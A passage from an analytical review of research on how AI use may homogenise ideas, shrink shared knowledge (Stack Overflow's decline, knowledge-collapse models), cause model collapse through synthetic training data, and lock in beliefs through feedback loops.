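The study attributes the narrowing to AI-assisted work moving towards areas with the most data. It can't prove that AI caused the narrowing, because ambitious scientists may be quicker both to adopt new tools and to move into crowded fields. AI papers also share technical vocabulary, which could make their subjects look more similar than they are. Most of the AI in these papers is specialised software for finding patterns in data, since the records go back long before chatbots. The study therefore supports the claim that a tool can draw researchers to the same areas, but provides little evidence about the effect of everyone reading the same AI summary.

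*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It associates the use of AI with higher scores on two measures of novelty and with more citations in both the short and long term. The results depended on how scientists used AI, and research that adapted it to the problems of a particular field did well on both novelty and citations.

Both findings can be true, for the same reason that the stories in Doshi and Hauser's study could be individually more original but more like one another. A paper is novel if it differs from earlier work, but a thousand laboratories can each do something new in the same small area of a field. A reviewer who assesses one grant proposal at a time would see a very creative period and could miss this overlap.

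### What remains when the AI is gone

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. People wrote one story or short essay, usually for pay and on a subject they hadn't chosen, and then answered a survey. They had no chance to argue with a friend or read opposing views. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that existing studies of collective diversity cover only a few tasks, AI systems and groups of users. It is unknown whether a shift of half a point would fade within days or build up over years of daily use, and Williams-Ceci and her colleagues did not test this.

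A few studies have followed people for longer. Qinghan Liu and colleagues had 61 students do creative tasks over a week, some of them with ChatGPT, and tested them again a month later. The students who had used ChatGPT lost the creative benefit as soon as they worked without it, but their ideas remained more alike. This combination is worrying, though the sample was very small. Costello's study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories is better evidence that AI can change people's beliefs durably. The effect lasted for two months, and the change was towards the truth.

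Sourati and colleagues review much of this research and argue that AI is making people more alike in their language, perspectives and ways of reasoning. They compare this to what happens when people recall an event together. The group's memories converge on the details someone mentioned, and everyone tends to forget the rest. An AI system that mentions the same details to millions of people could have this effect on a much larger scale.

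Their evidence is strongest for language. When a model polishes texts such as Reddit posts and personal essays, the texts vary less in complexity, and the author's politics, personality, gender or age becomes harder to tell. Sourati and colleagues report in an earlier version of the article that style is already becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. But people can express very different opinions in the same polished prose, and a uniform style may even help readers see exactly where two writers disagree.

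On reasoning, Sourati and colleagues rely more on what models do on their own than on changes in people. Some of the human evidence is also thin. One study found weaker brain connectivity among people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, but it had only 54 participants, and any tool that makes a task easier would be expected to reduce brain activity during it. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effects on thinking are an open question and call for studies that follow people over time.

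### When AI widens people's options

AI help can also make a group's ideas more varied, depending on what it replaces. In a 2024 experiment, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked over 800 people to think of new uses for everyday objects after seeing example ideas from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both. Seeing many AI ideas did not make individuals more creative, but it made the group's ideas more diverse. Doshi and Hauser, by contrast, had compared AI ideas with no ideas at all. People outside a laboratory are usually already influenced by something, so somebody who stops copying colleagues and starts using a chatbot may add to the variety around them.

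AI can also give people more knowledge to reason with. In an earlier experiment, Karell and colleagues found that people learned more about historical events from AI summaries than from human-written ones. Someone who understands what the Seattle strikers wanted is better able to disagree with the summary's slant and to argue with other people about the strike.

Board games provide the longest record of people learning from machines that are better than they are. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert's study of 52,000 online chess players. Feedback from AI was associated with better play, but players converged on similar opening moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After the program AlphaGo beat the world's best players, human players made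 better decisions and tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position. AlphaGo's games had shown that some moves were good even though generations of teachers had discouraged them.

That study measured novelty against past play, so the players could have been making the same new moves as each other, and many professionals do now study the same openings recommended by AI. But Go players can judge a borrowed move by the result of the game and by analysing the position afterwards, while someone who borrows a chatbot's view of the minimum wage gets no such feedback.

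## How AI use can shrink the shared stock of human knowledge

Records of professional Go games are public, so when a player finds a strong new move, rivals can study it the next day. Much of a society's knowledge builds up this way, as a by-product of people solving their own problems.

Suppose a programmer spends two hours finding out why an update broke her website, then posts the fix on a public forum. The post saves an hour for each of the next 500 people with the same fault, but she gains almost nothing from that. Economists call this kind of benefit to others a positive externality, and people produce too little of it because they do the work while others get most of the benefit. If a chatbot repairs her website in a minute, she has no reason to work out the cause and nothing to post. She is better off, and so are the next 500 people if the chatbot can help them too. But if the fault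 is new, the chatbot may know about it only because somebody else worked it out and wrote it down.

Researchers have built two formal models of how far this could go. Both call the result knowledge collapse but mean different things by it.

### Cheap answers and rare knowledge

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates a community of 25 people. In each round, a person can learn something through traditional research, learn more easily through AI, or do nothing. The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common facts and familiar arguments in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Traditional research draws a random point from the whole curve, while AI draws only from the middle.

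In the model, everyone who learns something adds it as a point to a public pool, and a curve fitted to the latest 100 points represents the public's view of the world. People get a larger reward the further their point moves this curve towards the truth, so a neglected fact brings a larger reward than a familiar one. Nobody knows in advance what they will find, but they can see how large the rewards from each method were in earlier rounds.

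Peterson measures the gap between the public's picture and the truth on a scale from 0, where the two curves match, to 1, where they don't overlap at all. If AI is no cheaper than research, the gap after nine generations is 0.09. If AI is 20 per cent cheaper, the gap is 0.22, which leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth by Peterson's calculation. With a 50 per cent discount, the gap is 0.40. (The paper gives the ratio for this case as 3.2, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.)

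These numbers depend on settings that Peterson chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. The default AI draws only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out over 40 per cent of the curve. When it leaves out only the outermost 5 per cent or so, the damage is minimal. People can also get rarer material from AI by asking for it. When Peterson asked several models what philosophers say human well-being depends on, Aristotle dominated the answers. When the request named a region, such as China or the Islamic world, the answers were spread much more evenly across thinkers.

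A community can also correct this loss itself. As more people rely on AI, rare knowledge becomes scarcer in the public pool, so the reward for finding it grows. If people notice this quickly, enough of them return to research to make up for the loss, even when AI is much easier to use. A historian who sees a colleague make her name with a neglected archive may look for another. But this works only if the person who finds the knowledge gets the reward. A café worker who documents how employers cut hours after a minimum-wage rise may greatly improve public understanding and get nothing for it.

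The gap keeps growing only if the model includes generational change. By default, a new generation arrives every ten rounds, assumes that existing public knowledge is all there is to know, and searches only within that range. Without generational change, the tails shrink once and then stay the same size. Knowledge collapse in Peterson's sense is progressive, so it requires people to forget that the missing knowledge existed.

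### Good advice and the reason to learn

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a more drastic outcome, in which a community's general knowledge disappears even though everyone gets excellent advice.

In the model, general knowledge is knowledge that many people can use, such as how a disease works or how wages affect employment. Personal knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms or a café's profit margin. The two are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful. A café owner who knows his exact margins still needs some idea of how customers react to higher prices.

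The same effort produces both personal and shared knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and adds slightly to what medicine knows. She does it for the patient, because her contribution to medicine is too small and too widely shared to affect her choice. In the model, AI advice supplies only personal knowledge. The better the advice, the less she gains by working the case out herself, so she makes less effort and contributes less to medicine.

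The stock of general knowledge then changes from one period to the next according to this equation:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + C) + S

X is the precision of general knowledge, meaning 1 divided by the variance of the error in what the community believes. C is the new human contribution, and S measures how much the world changes between periods. If X and C are both 5 and S is 0.1, precision first rises to 10, an error variance of 0.1. The world then changes, which raises the variance to 0.2 and brings precision back to 5. So a contribution of 5 is just enough to keep X at 5.

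Setting X(next) equal to X gives the level at which the stock settles for any fixed contribution:

X = (−C + √(C² + 4C/S)) / 2

In the model, general knowledge is good enough for a decision when its error is smaller than one unit. With S at 0.1, the results are:

| New contribution each period (C) | Level at which X settles | Chance that general knowledge is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 97% |
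| 1 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 67% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

A community can therefore lose 80 per cent of its new contributions and still have good enough general knowledge nine times out of ten. But if contributions stop entirely, X falls from 5 to 2.5 in two periods and keeps falling towards zero. Old beliefs become wrong as the world changes, and in this model only new contributions correct them.

### How the stock could reach a tipping point

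C is fixed in the table, but in the model a lower X also reduces C. When general knowledge is poor, personal knowledge is less useful, so people make even less effort to acquire it. If C falls from 5 to 1, it might therefore keep falling.

Zero knowledge becomes a trap only if people cut their effort sharply when its reward falls. In the model, the burden of effort e is e^α/α, where α is greater than 1, and a higher α means that extra effort becomes burdensome more quickly. The elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 per cent, is 1/(α − 1). The trap exists only if this elasticity is above 4, which means that α − 1 is below 1/4.

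The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain a small stock with the effort people choose to make. When X is close to zero, a stock half as large takes only a quarter of the effort to maintain. The reward for effort is roughly proportional to the square root of X, so halving X divides the reward by about 1.41. If the elasticity is 4, people divide their effort by 1.41 to the fourth power, which is 4, and this is just enough to maintain the smaller stock. If it is 6, they divide their effort by 8, and the stock shrinks further. If it is 2, they only halve their effort, which is more than the smaller stock needs, so the stock recovers.

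When the elasticity is above 4, a community can have two stable outcomes, a large stock of general knowledge or none, with a threshold between them. More accurate AI advice raises the threshold. Beyond a certain accuracy, the better outcome disappears, and the stock falls toward zero whatever its initial size. When the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge declines smoothly as AI improves, and approaches zero only as the advice becomes almost perfect. In both cases people are best off with moderately accurate advice, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues consider limiting AI's accuracy.

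Nobody has measured this elasticity for learning. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call it the model's "unmeasured linchpin" and expect it to vary greatly between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning partly because of licences, liability and reputation, which still matter when a machine gives good answers. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, also acknowledges in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), that mandatory training makes learning "sticky".

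An elasticity above 4 would be very high compared with other behaviour. Economists usually estimate that the elasticity of working hours with respect to wages is below 1. Learning may be easier to give up than paid work, especially for someone who only wants to know whether to believe a politician's claim about the minimum wage. Still, in most professions a smooth decline seems more likely than a sudden collapse.

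### How much depends on the assumptions

The complete loss of general knowledge also depends on the assumption that personal advice is worthless without such knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease. But a patient who gets the right prescription can recover without knowing any pathology. If advice had even a little value on its own, people would still have some reason to make an effort when the stock of general knowledge was zero. That effort would add to the stock, so it could not stay at zero.

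In the basic model, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi object that AI already contributes, citing AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues had anticipated this objection in an extension where AI makes a fixed contribution, which has the same effect in the equation as adding to C. Zero is then no longer a stable outcome, but more accurate advice still discourages human effort and lowers X.

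That last result depends on AI's contribution staying the same as its advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi instead let the contribution grow with accuracy, so better AI can increase the stock. They also point out that AI can help people share what they find, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a report that other doctors can read. Which effect is larger probably depends on how easily people can check AI's discoveries. For example, a computer can verify a formal proof but not a claim about the minimum wage.

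A further extension allows for AI also pooling human findings more effectively. The conclusion then holds only if pooling doesn't improve too quickly as AI's advice becomes more accurate. In another extension, people can partly separate learning for themselves from learning that helps others. The weaker the link between the two, the higher the elasticity needed for a trap. If halving effort reduces the public contribution by only about 30 per cent, the elasticity needed rises from 4 to 8.

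In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for leaving out older people. Each period in the model has a new set of identical people who learn only for their own immediate benefit. Real communities also include experienced people who maintain and pass on knowledge for the sake of children, apprentices or their own reputation. Robbins borrows the idea from anthropologists who argue that grandmothers' help with raising children shaped the evolution of long human lives.

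Even a small group of such people would prevent complete collapse, because their contribution doesn't depend on what AI offers them. If retired engineers, teachers and hobbyists together contributed 0.1, or 2 per cent of the original 5, general knowledge would still be good enough about two times in three. But today's experts learned by doing the beginner's work that AI now does well. If young people stop doing that work, fewer of them will have much to pass on when they are old. Robbins's objection therefore makes a collapse within one generation unlikely, but it is less reassuring about the next generation.

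Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, accepts the danger but attributes it to institutions more than to AI. He argues that markets pay well for private predictions, which a company can sell, and badly for checking claims, repeating studies and reasoning in public. He believes something like knowledge collapse has already happened to skilled trades in Britain, though he gives no figures. This points to a gap in the model he discusses, which treats all general knowledge as a by-product of private effort. Universities, statistical offices and newspapers pay people to produce general knowledge, so the supply could hold up even if individuals learned less, or fall if those institutions lost their income.

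Earlier fears of this kind have mostly proved exaggerated. Peterson mentions Yeh Meng-te, who complained in twelfth-century China that the spread of books had led scholars to stop memorising and comparing texts and to repeat each other's errors. Kallel and El Louadi regard such cases as a reason to be sceptical of such fears, but note that AI can take over the reasoning that books stored and spread.

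The model explains how a community might come to know less, but not how everyone in a community with plenty of information could be wrong in the same way. In the model, contributions to general knowledge are noisy but unbiased, so pooling more of them always helps. In Zollman's simulations of doctors, by contrast, sharing every result with everyone could lead a whole community to abandon a good treatment.

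### The decline of Stack Overflow

Most of the evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers have asked and answered questions in public since 2008. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity fell by about 25 per cent, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Monthly new questions fell from over 100,000 in November 2022 to fewer than 5,000 in December 2025, according to the site's public data.

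A fall in questions does not necessarily mean that knowledge is lost, because many beginners' questions already had answers on the site. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 per cent before ChatGPT to about 7 per cent three years after its release, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Easier questions declined mainly in topics that people had already written a lot about, where language models had the most text to learn from.

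Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists. But their figures are shares of a shrinking total number of questions. The advanced share rose by a factor of about 3.6, so the number of advanced questions fell if the total fell by more than 72 per cent. If questions about Python declined as much as questions on the site as a whole, the number of advanced Python questions has fallen by roughly four fifths.

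Kallel and El Louadi suggest that people may use the time AI saves to work on harder problems, whose solutions would add more to public knowledge. If programmers were doing this on Stack Overflow, the number of hard questions should have risen. But programmers may be publishing their solutions elsewhere, for example as shared code, which a count of questions would miss.

Another possibility is that the reasoning has moved into private chats. Kallel and El Louadi point out that a count from a single website can't show whether people have stopped producing knowledge or now produce it elsewhere. If AI companies learn from those chats, other users may still benefit from the reasoning in them. But moving the reasoning out of public view weakens error correction. A user who corrects a chatbot usually corrects it only for that conversation, whereas on Stack Overflow others can vote down a wrong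 answer and explain the mistake beneath it, where later visitors will see the explanation.

*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that the decline was concentrated among newer users, while experienced contributors stayed. This supports Robbins's view that some people keep contributing whatever AI offers, but also the worry about who will replace them.

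Some of the remaining answers may contain less independent work than they seem to. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) looked for words typical of language models in answers across Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Among 9,573 people who posted regularly both before and after ChatGPT's release, the use of such words increased more on sites with a lot of code, although the result was statistically significant on only one measure. Long-standing contributors may have begun writing with AI, but the words can't show whether it supplied the solution or only tidied up the English.

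### How much of the decline is due to AI

Stack Overflow had problems before ChatGPT. New questions peaked in the mid-2010s, newcomers complained about strict moderators, and many common questions already had good answers. Programmers were also moving their discussions elsewhere, including to private chat groups.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, show how easily such trends can look like an effect of AI. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice on subjects such as law or personal finance with 90 hobby communities whose posts a chatbot could less easily replace. If ChatGPT had replaced requests for advice, the advice communities should have shrunk relative to the hobby communities. Instead, their posts increased by an estimated 5.1 per cent in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and the data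 ruled out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent.

They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Posting trends in different types of community were already diverging, often by as much as the effects other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. Posts in communities for casual curiosity, for example, fell by 18 per cent relative to the hobby groups after the release, but had already been falling at about that rate. AI-written posts did not explain the steady total either. Their share rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones, too little to hide even the smallest fall earlier studies of Reddit had reported.

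This is good evidence that people did not stop asking each other for advice. Ibrahim and Zaki also suggest that existing trends could explain the published estimates in general, including those for Stack Overflow. That is possible for the early figures, which range from 14 to 25 per cent, but a fall of over 95 per cent in three years is much harder to explain without AI. Han and colleagues also looked for a similar change in topics between 2019 and 2022 and found none. The two websites may serve different needs. A programmer usually wants working code and doesn't care who wrote it, while someone asking Reddit about a difficult landlord may want to hear from someone who has dealt with one.

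### Wikipedia and news publishers

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. A 2025 study by Liang Lyu and colleagues found that, among new and popular articles, those on subjects ChatGPT could explain well lost more readers and edits after its release than those on other subjects. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the effects on contributions as "bounded". Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote the 2025 study, so it is not independent support for their model. Their paper says the evidence "strongly indicates" that AI caused Stack Overflow's decline, and it describes Wikipedia's pattern as seemingly similar. The MIT Stone Center calls the evidence from both sites "suggestive".

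In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that people were viewing about 8 per cent fewer pages than a year earlier. It attributed the fall to AI answers in search and to young people looking for information on social video sites. The foundation had just improved its methods for detecting automated visits, which shows how uncertain such counts are. Wikipedia's volunteers and donors come from its readers, so a lasting fall could reduce contributions later, even though losing readers doesn't itself remove knowledge from the encyclopaedia.

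News publishers depend on visitors more directly, because visitors bring in advertising and subscriptions. In January 2026, the Reuters Institute published data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites had fallen by about a third worldwide in a year. Google has said that the total clicks it sends to websites are fairly stable. Publishers also lose visitors when Google changes its ranking rules or when readers move to video apps, and the Chartbeat figures can't separate these causes from the effect of AI.

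AI can reduce the knowledge that publishers produce by reducing their income. A reporter who interviews café workers about their shifts is paid to produce general knowledge, so she will continue even if a chatbot has answered her own questions, unless the newspaper can no longer afford her. Peterson therefore recommends tracking how AI affects the income of journalists who produce information, separately from those who only pass it on. A fall in traffic may hurt the second group first, since a chatbot can easily replace a rewritten press release. But many newspapers fund their original reporting partly with revenue from visitors to these routine articles.

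## How AI outputs return as beliefs and training data

A newspaper that can no longer afford its reporters may fill some of the space with AI-written articles. Later models will probably learn from those articles and from what readers write after reading them. Models' answers return in the same way, because people read them and what they write next helps to train later models. A mistake that survives every step then looks as if many people had confirmed it.

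Such loops existed before AI. Medical textbooks copied the wrong size limit for airborne particles from one another for decades, and each copy made the figure look better established. An AI system could speed this up, because it is trained on text from many people and answers questions for many more.

### Two routes back to the model

In the machine loop, text written by one model goes straight into another's training data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites evidence of AI-generated material in web content, in datasets researchers use to test models, and even in work they pay people to do by hand. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the online workers they hired to summarise texts had used a language model.

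AI outputs can also return to training data through people's beliefs. Suppose the café owner learns from a chatbot to see the minimum wage as a question about job losses, and later writes his own post about them. A filter that removes AI-written text from the training data would rightly keep his post, because he wrote it. Models also learn from people's ratings of answers, so his new belief could influence a model even if he never wrote it down.

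### What disappears first

Researchers have studied the machine loop more. Its main danger is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in a model trained repeatedly on model-generated data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe two stages in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Early on, the model loses information about rare cases, which is hard to notice because its overall performance may stay steady or even seem to improve. Later, it confuses concepts and loses most of its variety. In one experiment, they trained a small model on its own output for nine generations and gave it a passage about church towers to continue. It produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

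Rare cases disappear first largely because of chance. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 documents say a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and one says it leads employers to cut hours. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them mentions hours is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If none does, no later model can recover the claim. After ten generations, there is about an 84 per cent chance that it has disappeared, whereas the claim about employment will most likely still appear in between 500 and 700 documents.

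Real models also make errors that aren't due to chance. A model may be too simple to represent some pattern in the text, or training may fail to find the best version of the model. These errors also build up when each model learns from the previous one's output.

### Why keeping human text prevents the worst

The jackrabbit experiment and the example with 1,000 documents both throw the original text away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, examined what happens if developers keep it and add each model's output to the pile. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, replacing the data every time makes the error after ten rounds ten times as large as after the first. If the data accumulates, each round's output makes up a smaller share of the total, and the error after ten rounds is only

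1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

times as large. However many rounds follow, it never exceeds about 1.65 times. Their experiments with real models agreed. Accumulation is also closer to what happens in practice, since nobody deletes the web every year.

Adding synthetic text can still harm a model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports a finding by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues that, even when data accumulates, the final model does worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

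These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used different standards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error keeps growing, while Dohmatob's group asked whether more data keeps reducing it. Both findings can hold because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that keeping enough real data in the mix can prevent it.

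Checking synthetic text before training on it also helps, according to work cited in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026). People already do some of this checking unintentionally. Programmers usually run AI-written code before publishing it, so the code that reaches the web works more often than the code models produce, but claims about a topic like the minimum wage don't go through a similar test.

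An archive of human text also lacks anything written after it was made. Text from 2022 can't show how cafés responded to a wage rise in 2026. Keeping the archive stops AI systems from forgetting what it contains, but they can learn about new events only if people keep recording them. The models of knowledge collapse give some reason to doubt that people will.

### Dividing the data among more models

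Most research on model collapse examines a single model trained on its own output. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models trained on one another's output do better. They started with identical copies of a small language model and divided a fixed set of about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text equally among them, with no overlap. One model got all the text, two got half each, and so on up to 16 models with about 50,000 tokens each. After training, every model generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the models, and trained them again, for ten rounds in all.

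The models were scored by perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token in real Wikipedia text. A single model did best at first because it had seen all the data, but its perplexity then rose quickly. The 16 models began badly and improved. When perplexity was averaged over all the rounds so far, one model was best for only the first three rounds (two for a second type of model). Over the full ten rounds, four models had the best average.

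A model learns little from its own text, but text from a model with different training may contain something it lacks. Splitting the training data among more models makes them more different but leaves each with less to learn from, so adding models stops helping when the loss of data outweighs the gain from exchange. The best number of models depends on the setting. With models nearly three times as large, the best number over ten rounds rose from four to 16, the most that Hodel and West tried, so the optimum could be higher. The best number also kept rising when they ran the original experiment for 20 rounds.

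Hodel and West repeated the experiment with 10 per cent of the synthetic text replaced by real text in every round. This helped the single model most, which narrowed the differences, but the best number of models still changed over the rounds in much the same way. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, found less benefit from variety. When all the training text was synthetic, drawing it from several models instead of one lowered perplexity by about two points, a barely significant result. When half the text was real, the benefit disappeared. Wang varied the sources of one model's data, while Hodel and West varied the number of models trained. But half real text is probably closer to current practice than 10 per cent, so the benefit of more models may be smaller outside the laboratory.

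The models in these experiments were also thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. Hodel and West's models differed only because each was trained on a random part of Wikipedia, whereas major companies train theirs on much the same text. In a further test, adding more similar models did not prevent collapse, but pairing two different types worked better than pairing two of the same type. A dozen chatbots trained on the same web pages may therefore offer less protection than four trained on different sources.

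### An AI that learns from the people it advises

Unlike these experiments, which don't include people, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on them. It extends DeGroot's averaging model by adding an AI aggregator, an AI system treated as a single intermediary that combines many people's beliefs and sends the result back to them. Daron Acemoglu and Asuman Ozdaglar worked on both this model and the one in which good advice discourages learning.

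Each person starts with one piece of evidence and gets no more. In every round, people and the AI then update as follows:

person's new belief = (1 − b) × average belief of the people they listen to + b × AI's output

AI's new output = ρ × its old output + (1 − ρ) × average belief in its training data

Here b is how much people rely on the AI, and ρ (rho) is how much of its old output the AI keeps, so a low ρ means fast updating. The average in the second line can give some groups more weight than others, as training data does when some people write more online. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between that belief and the unweighted average of everyone's original evidence, which is the best estimate the group could have made.

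Suppose one person in five has seen an employer cut hours after a minimum-wage rise (evidence of 1) and the rest have not (evidence of 0). The best estimate is 0.2. Everyone hears from everyone equally, so they all reach 0.2 in a single round. But those who saw hours cut don't write online, so the AI trains only on the others and its estimate starts at 0. Let b be 0.3 and ρ be 0.7.

| Round | What people believe | AI's output |
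|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.116 | 0.084 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 0.094 |
| In the end | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The AI's starting output has a weight of b/(b + 1 − ρ) in the final belief. In this example, the weight is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so people settle on 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the learning gap grows from zero to 0.1. From the second round on, the AI's training data reflects what everyone believes, including those who saw hours cut. But by then people have moved towards the AI's first answer, and the group never corrects the error because nobody gets new evidence.

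In this example the AI only changes how much each person's evidence counts, so the example can't show why fast updating might be dangerous. Fast updating helps here because, with ρ at 0.1, the AI moves away from its bad starting point sooner, the weight falls to a quarter, and people settle on 0.15. The paper's result about speed depends on a network in which people listen mainly to their own group.

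### Fast updating in a divided society

The paper's formulas produce a learning gap even without AI. Suppose a population has two groups, one twice as large as the other, and people are ten times as likely to be connected to a given member of their own group as to a given member of the other. Someone in the minority then gives about 17 per cent of their attention to the majority, while someone in the majority gives the minority about 5 per cent. As a result, the minority moves towards the majority three and a half times as fast as the majority moves towards it. Although the minority is a third of the population, it has only 22 per cent of the influence on the final belief.

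An AI could reduce this gap by giving the minority's evidence its proper weight. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues ask whether one set of training weights can do so reliably across a range of segregation levels, however much each group relies on the AI. They prove that a range of training weights works if the AI updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but that no range works if it updates faster.

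An AI that updates quickly closely follows people's current beliefs, which the majority's extra influence has already distorted, and returns the distortion to them as if it were new information. An AI that updates very slowly keeps repeating its first survey of people's original evidence, so people converge on that survey, and the result is good if the survey was fair.

The theorem's test requires an AI to help in every divided society, so a system that helped in 99 out of 100 would still fail. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that a fast AI makes a society worse informed. The proof also assumes a range that extends to extreme segregation. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, people at the top of the range are more than 40 times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups. The researchers say that these conditions simplify the analysis and may not be necessary.

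Rebalancing the training data doesn't always help. In this example, if both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority gets more than 80 per cent of the training weight, the AI always makes things worse, and the harm grows with segregation. Favouring the minority in training can help when segregation is moderate. But it overcorrects when the groups mix a lot, and it also does harm when they hardly mix, because they have too little contact to restrain the AI's influence.

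Slow updating looks good in this model partly because all the evidence arrives at the start. In April 2020, an AI that was slow to update would have kept telling head teachers that COVID-19 was not airborne. Real systems need to pick up new evidence quickly without mistaking the spread of their own answers for new evidence, and the model doesn't show how to tell the two apart.

### One aggregator or several

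In a second version, each group has first-hand evidence on a different topic. One might know about local health services and the other about local employers. Each topic has its own local aggregator, which learns from the group that knows the topic. That group also relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues give local newspapers as one example of such an aggregator. They prove that people learn more about both topics with these aggregators than with none, however fast the aggregators update.

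They also prove that replacing the two aggregators with one global aggregator makes people worse informed about at least one topic. The global aggregator uses the same training weights for every topic, but it should give weight only to the first group on health and only to the second on jobs. Any compromise between the two makes it less accurate on at least one of them.

This result depends heavily on how the researchers define a global system. A real language model can draw on doctors' writing when someone asks about ulcers and on economists' writing when someone asks about wages. The local aggregators do well because the researchers assume that each one learns from the right people, which a real local newspaper may not do. The comparison is more convincing for subjects on which the informed group writes little, since a language model trained on the whole web will learn about those mostly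 from outsiders.

### When new evidence stops counting

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who keep receiving new evidence, and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The paper defines lock-in as an idea becoming dominant and staying so while its alternatives fade. In the model, many people try to estimate the same number. In every round, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and consults an AI that learns from what all of them believe.

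Everyone makes the same mistake, which is to treat the AI as an independent source. A person's early measurements influence the AI, and when the AI's answer comes back, the person counts them again. Suppose that people give the AI's belief a fraction λ₂ of the weight it claims, and that the AI does the same to each person's belief with a fraction λ₁. Each trip around the loop then multiplies the weight of old evidence by

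number of people × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people, a λ₁ of 0.1 and a λ₂ of 0.05, the product of the three is 0.5. Old evidence counts once, then an extra half, then a quarter, and so on. Its total weight never more than doubles, so new measurements eventually correct any early error. If λ₂ is 0.2, the product is 2. The weight of old evidence then doubles on every trip, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate and soon make no difference. Qiu and colleagues prove that above a product of 1, the group never settles on the truth. In their simulations, the group converged on a false value in every run with a product of 1.1 and kept growing more confident in it.

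If the AI treats each user's opinion as a separate piece of evidence, trust only slightly above a tenth in each direction is enough for lock-in with 100 people, and lock-in would seem almost unavoidable for a chatbot with a billion users. If the AI instead treats the average of its users as a single opinion, λ₁ is 1 divided by the number of people, and the product is just λ₂. Lock-in then happens only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. They also mention forces outside the model, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from imitating people.

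They then ran simulations in ordinary language. A hundred agents, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on questions such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an expert whose only information was the agents' opinions. It summarised these, and the agents revised their views after reading the summary. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, their average moved from about 0.5 to 0.9.

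Simple averaging would have left that group near 0.5, so the model probably biased the result, either in the summaries or in how the agents reacted to them. The agents were also copies of one model, told how far to trust the expert and given no evidence about the topic. People are more stubborn and varied, and they sometimes find things out for themselves.

### Chat logs around model updates

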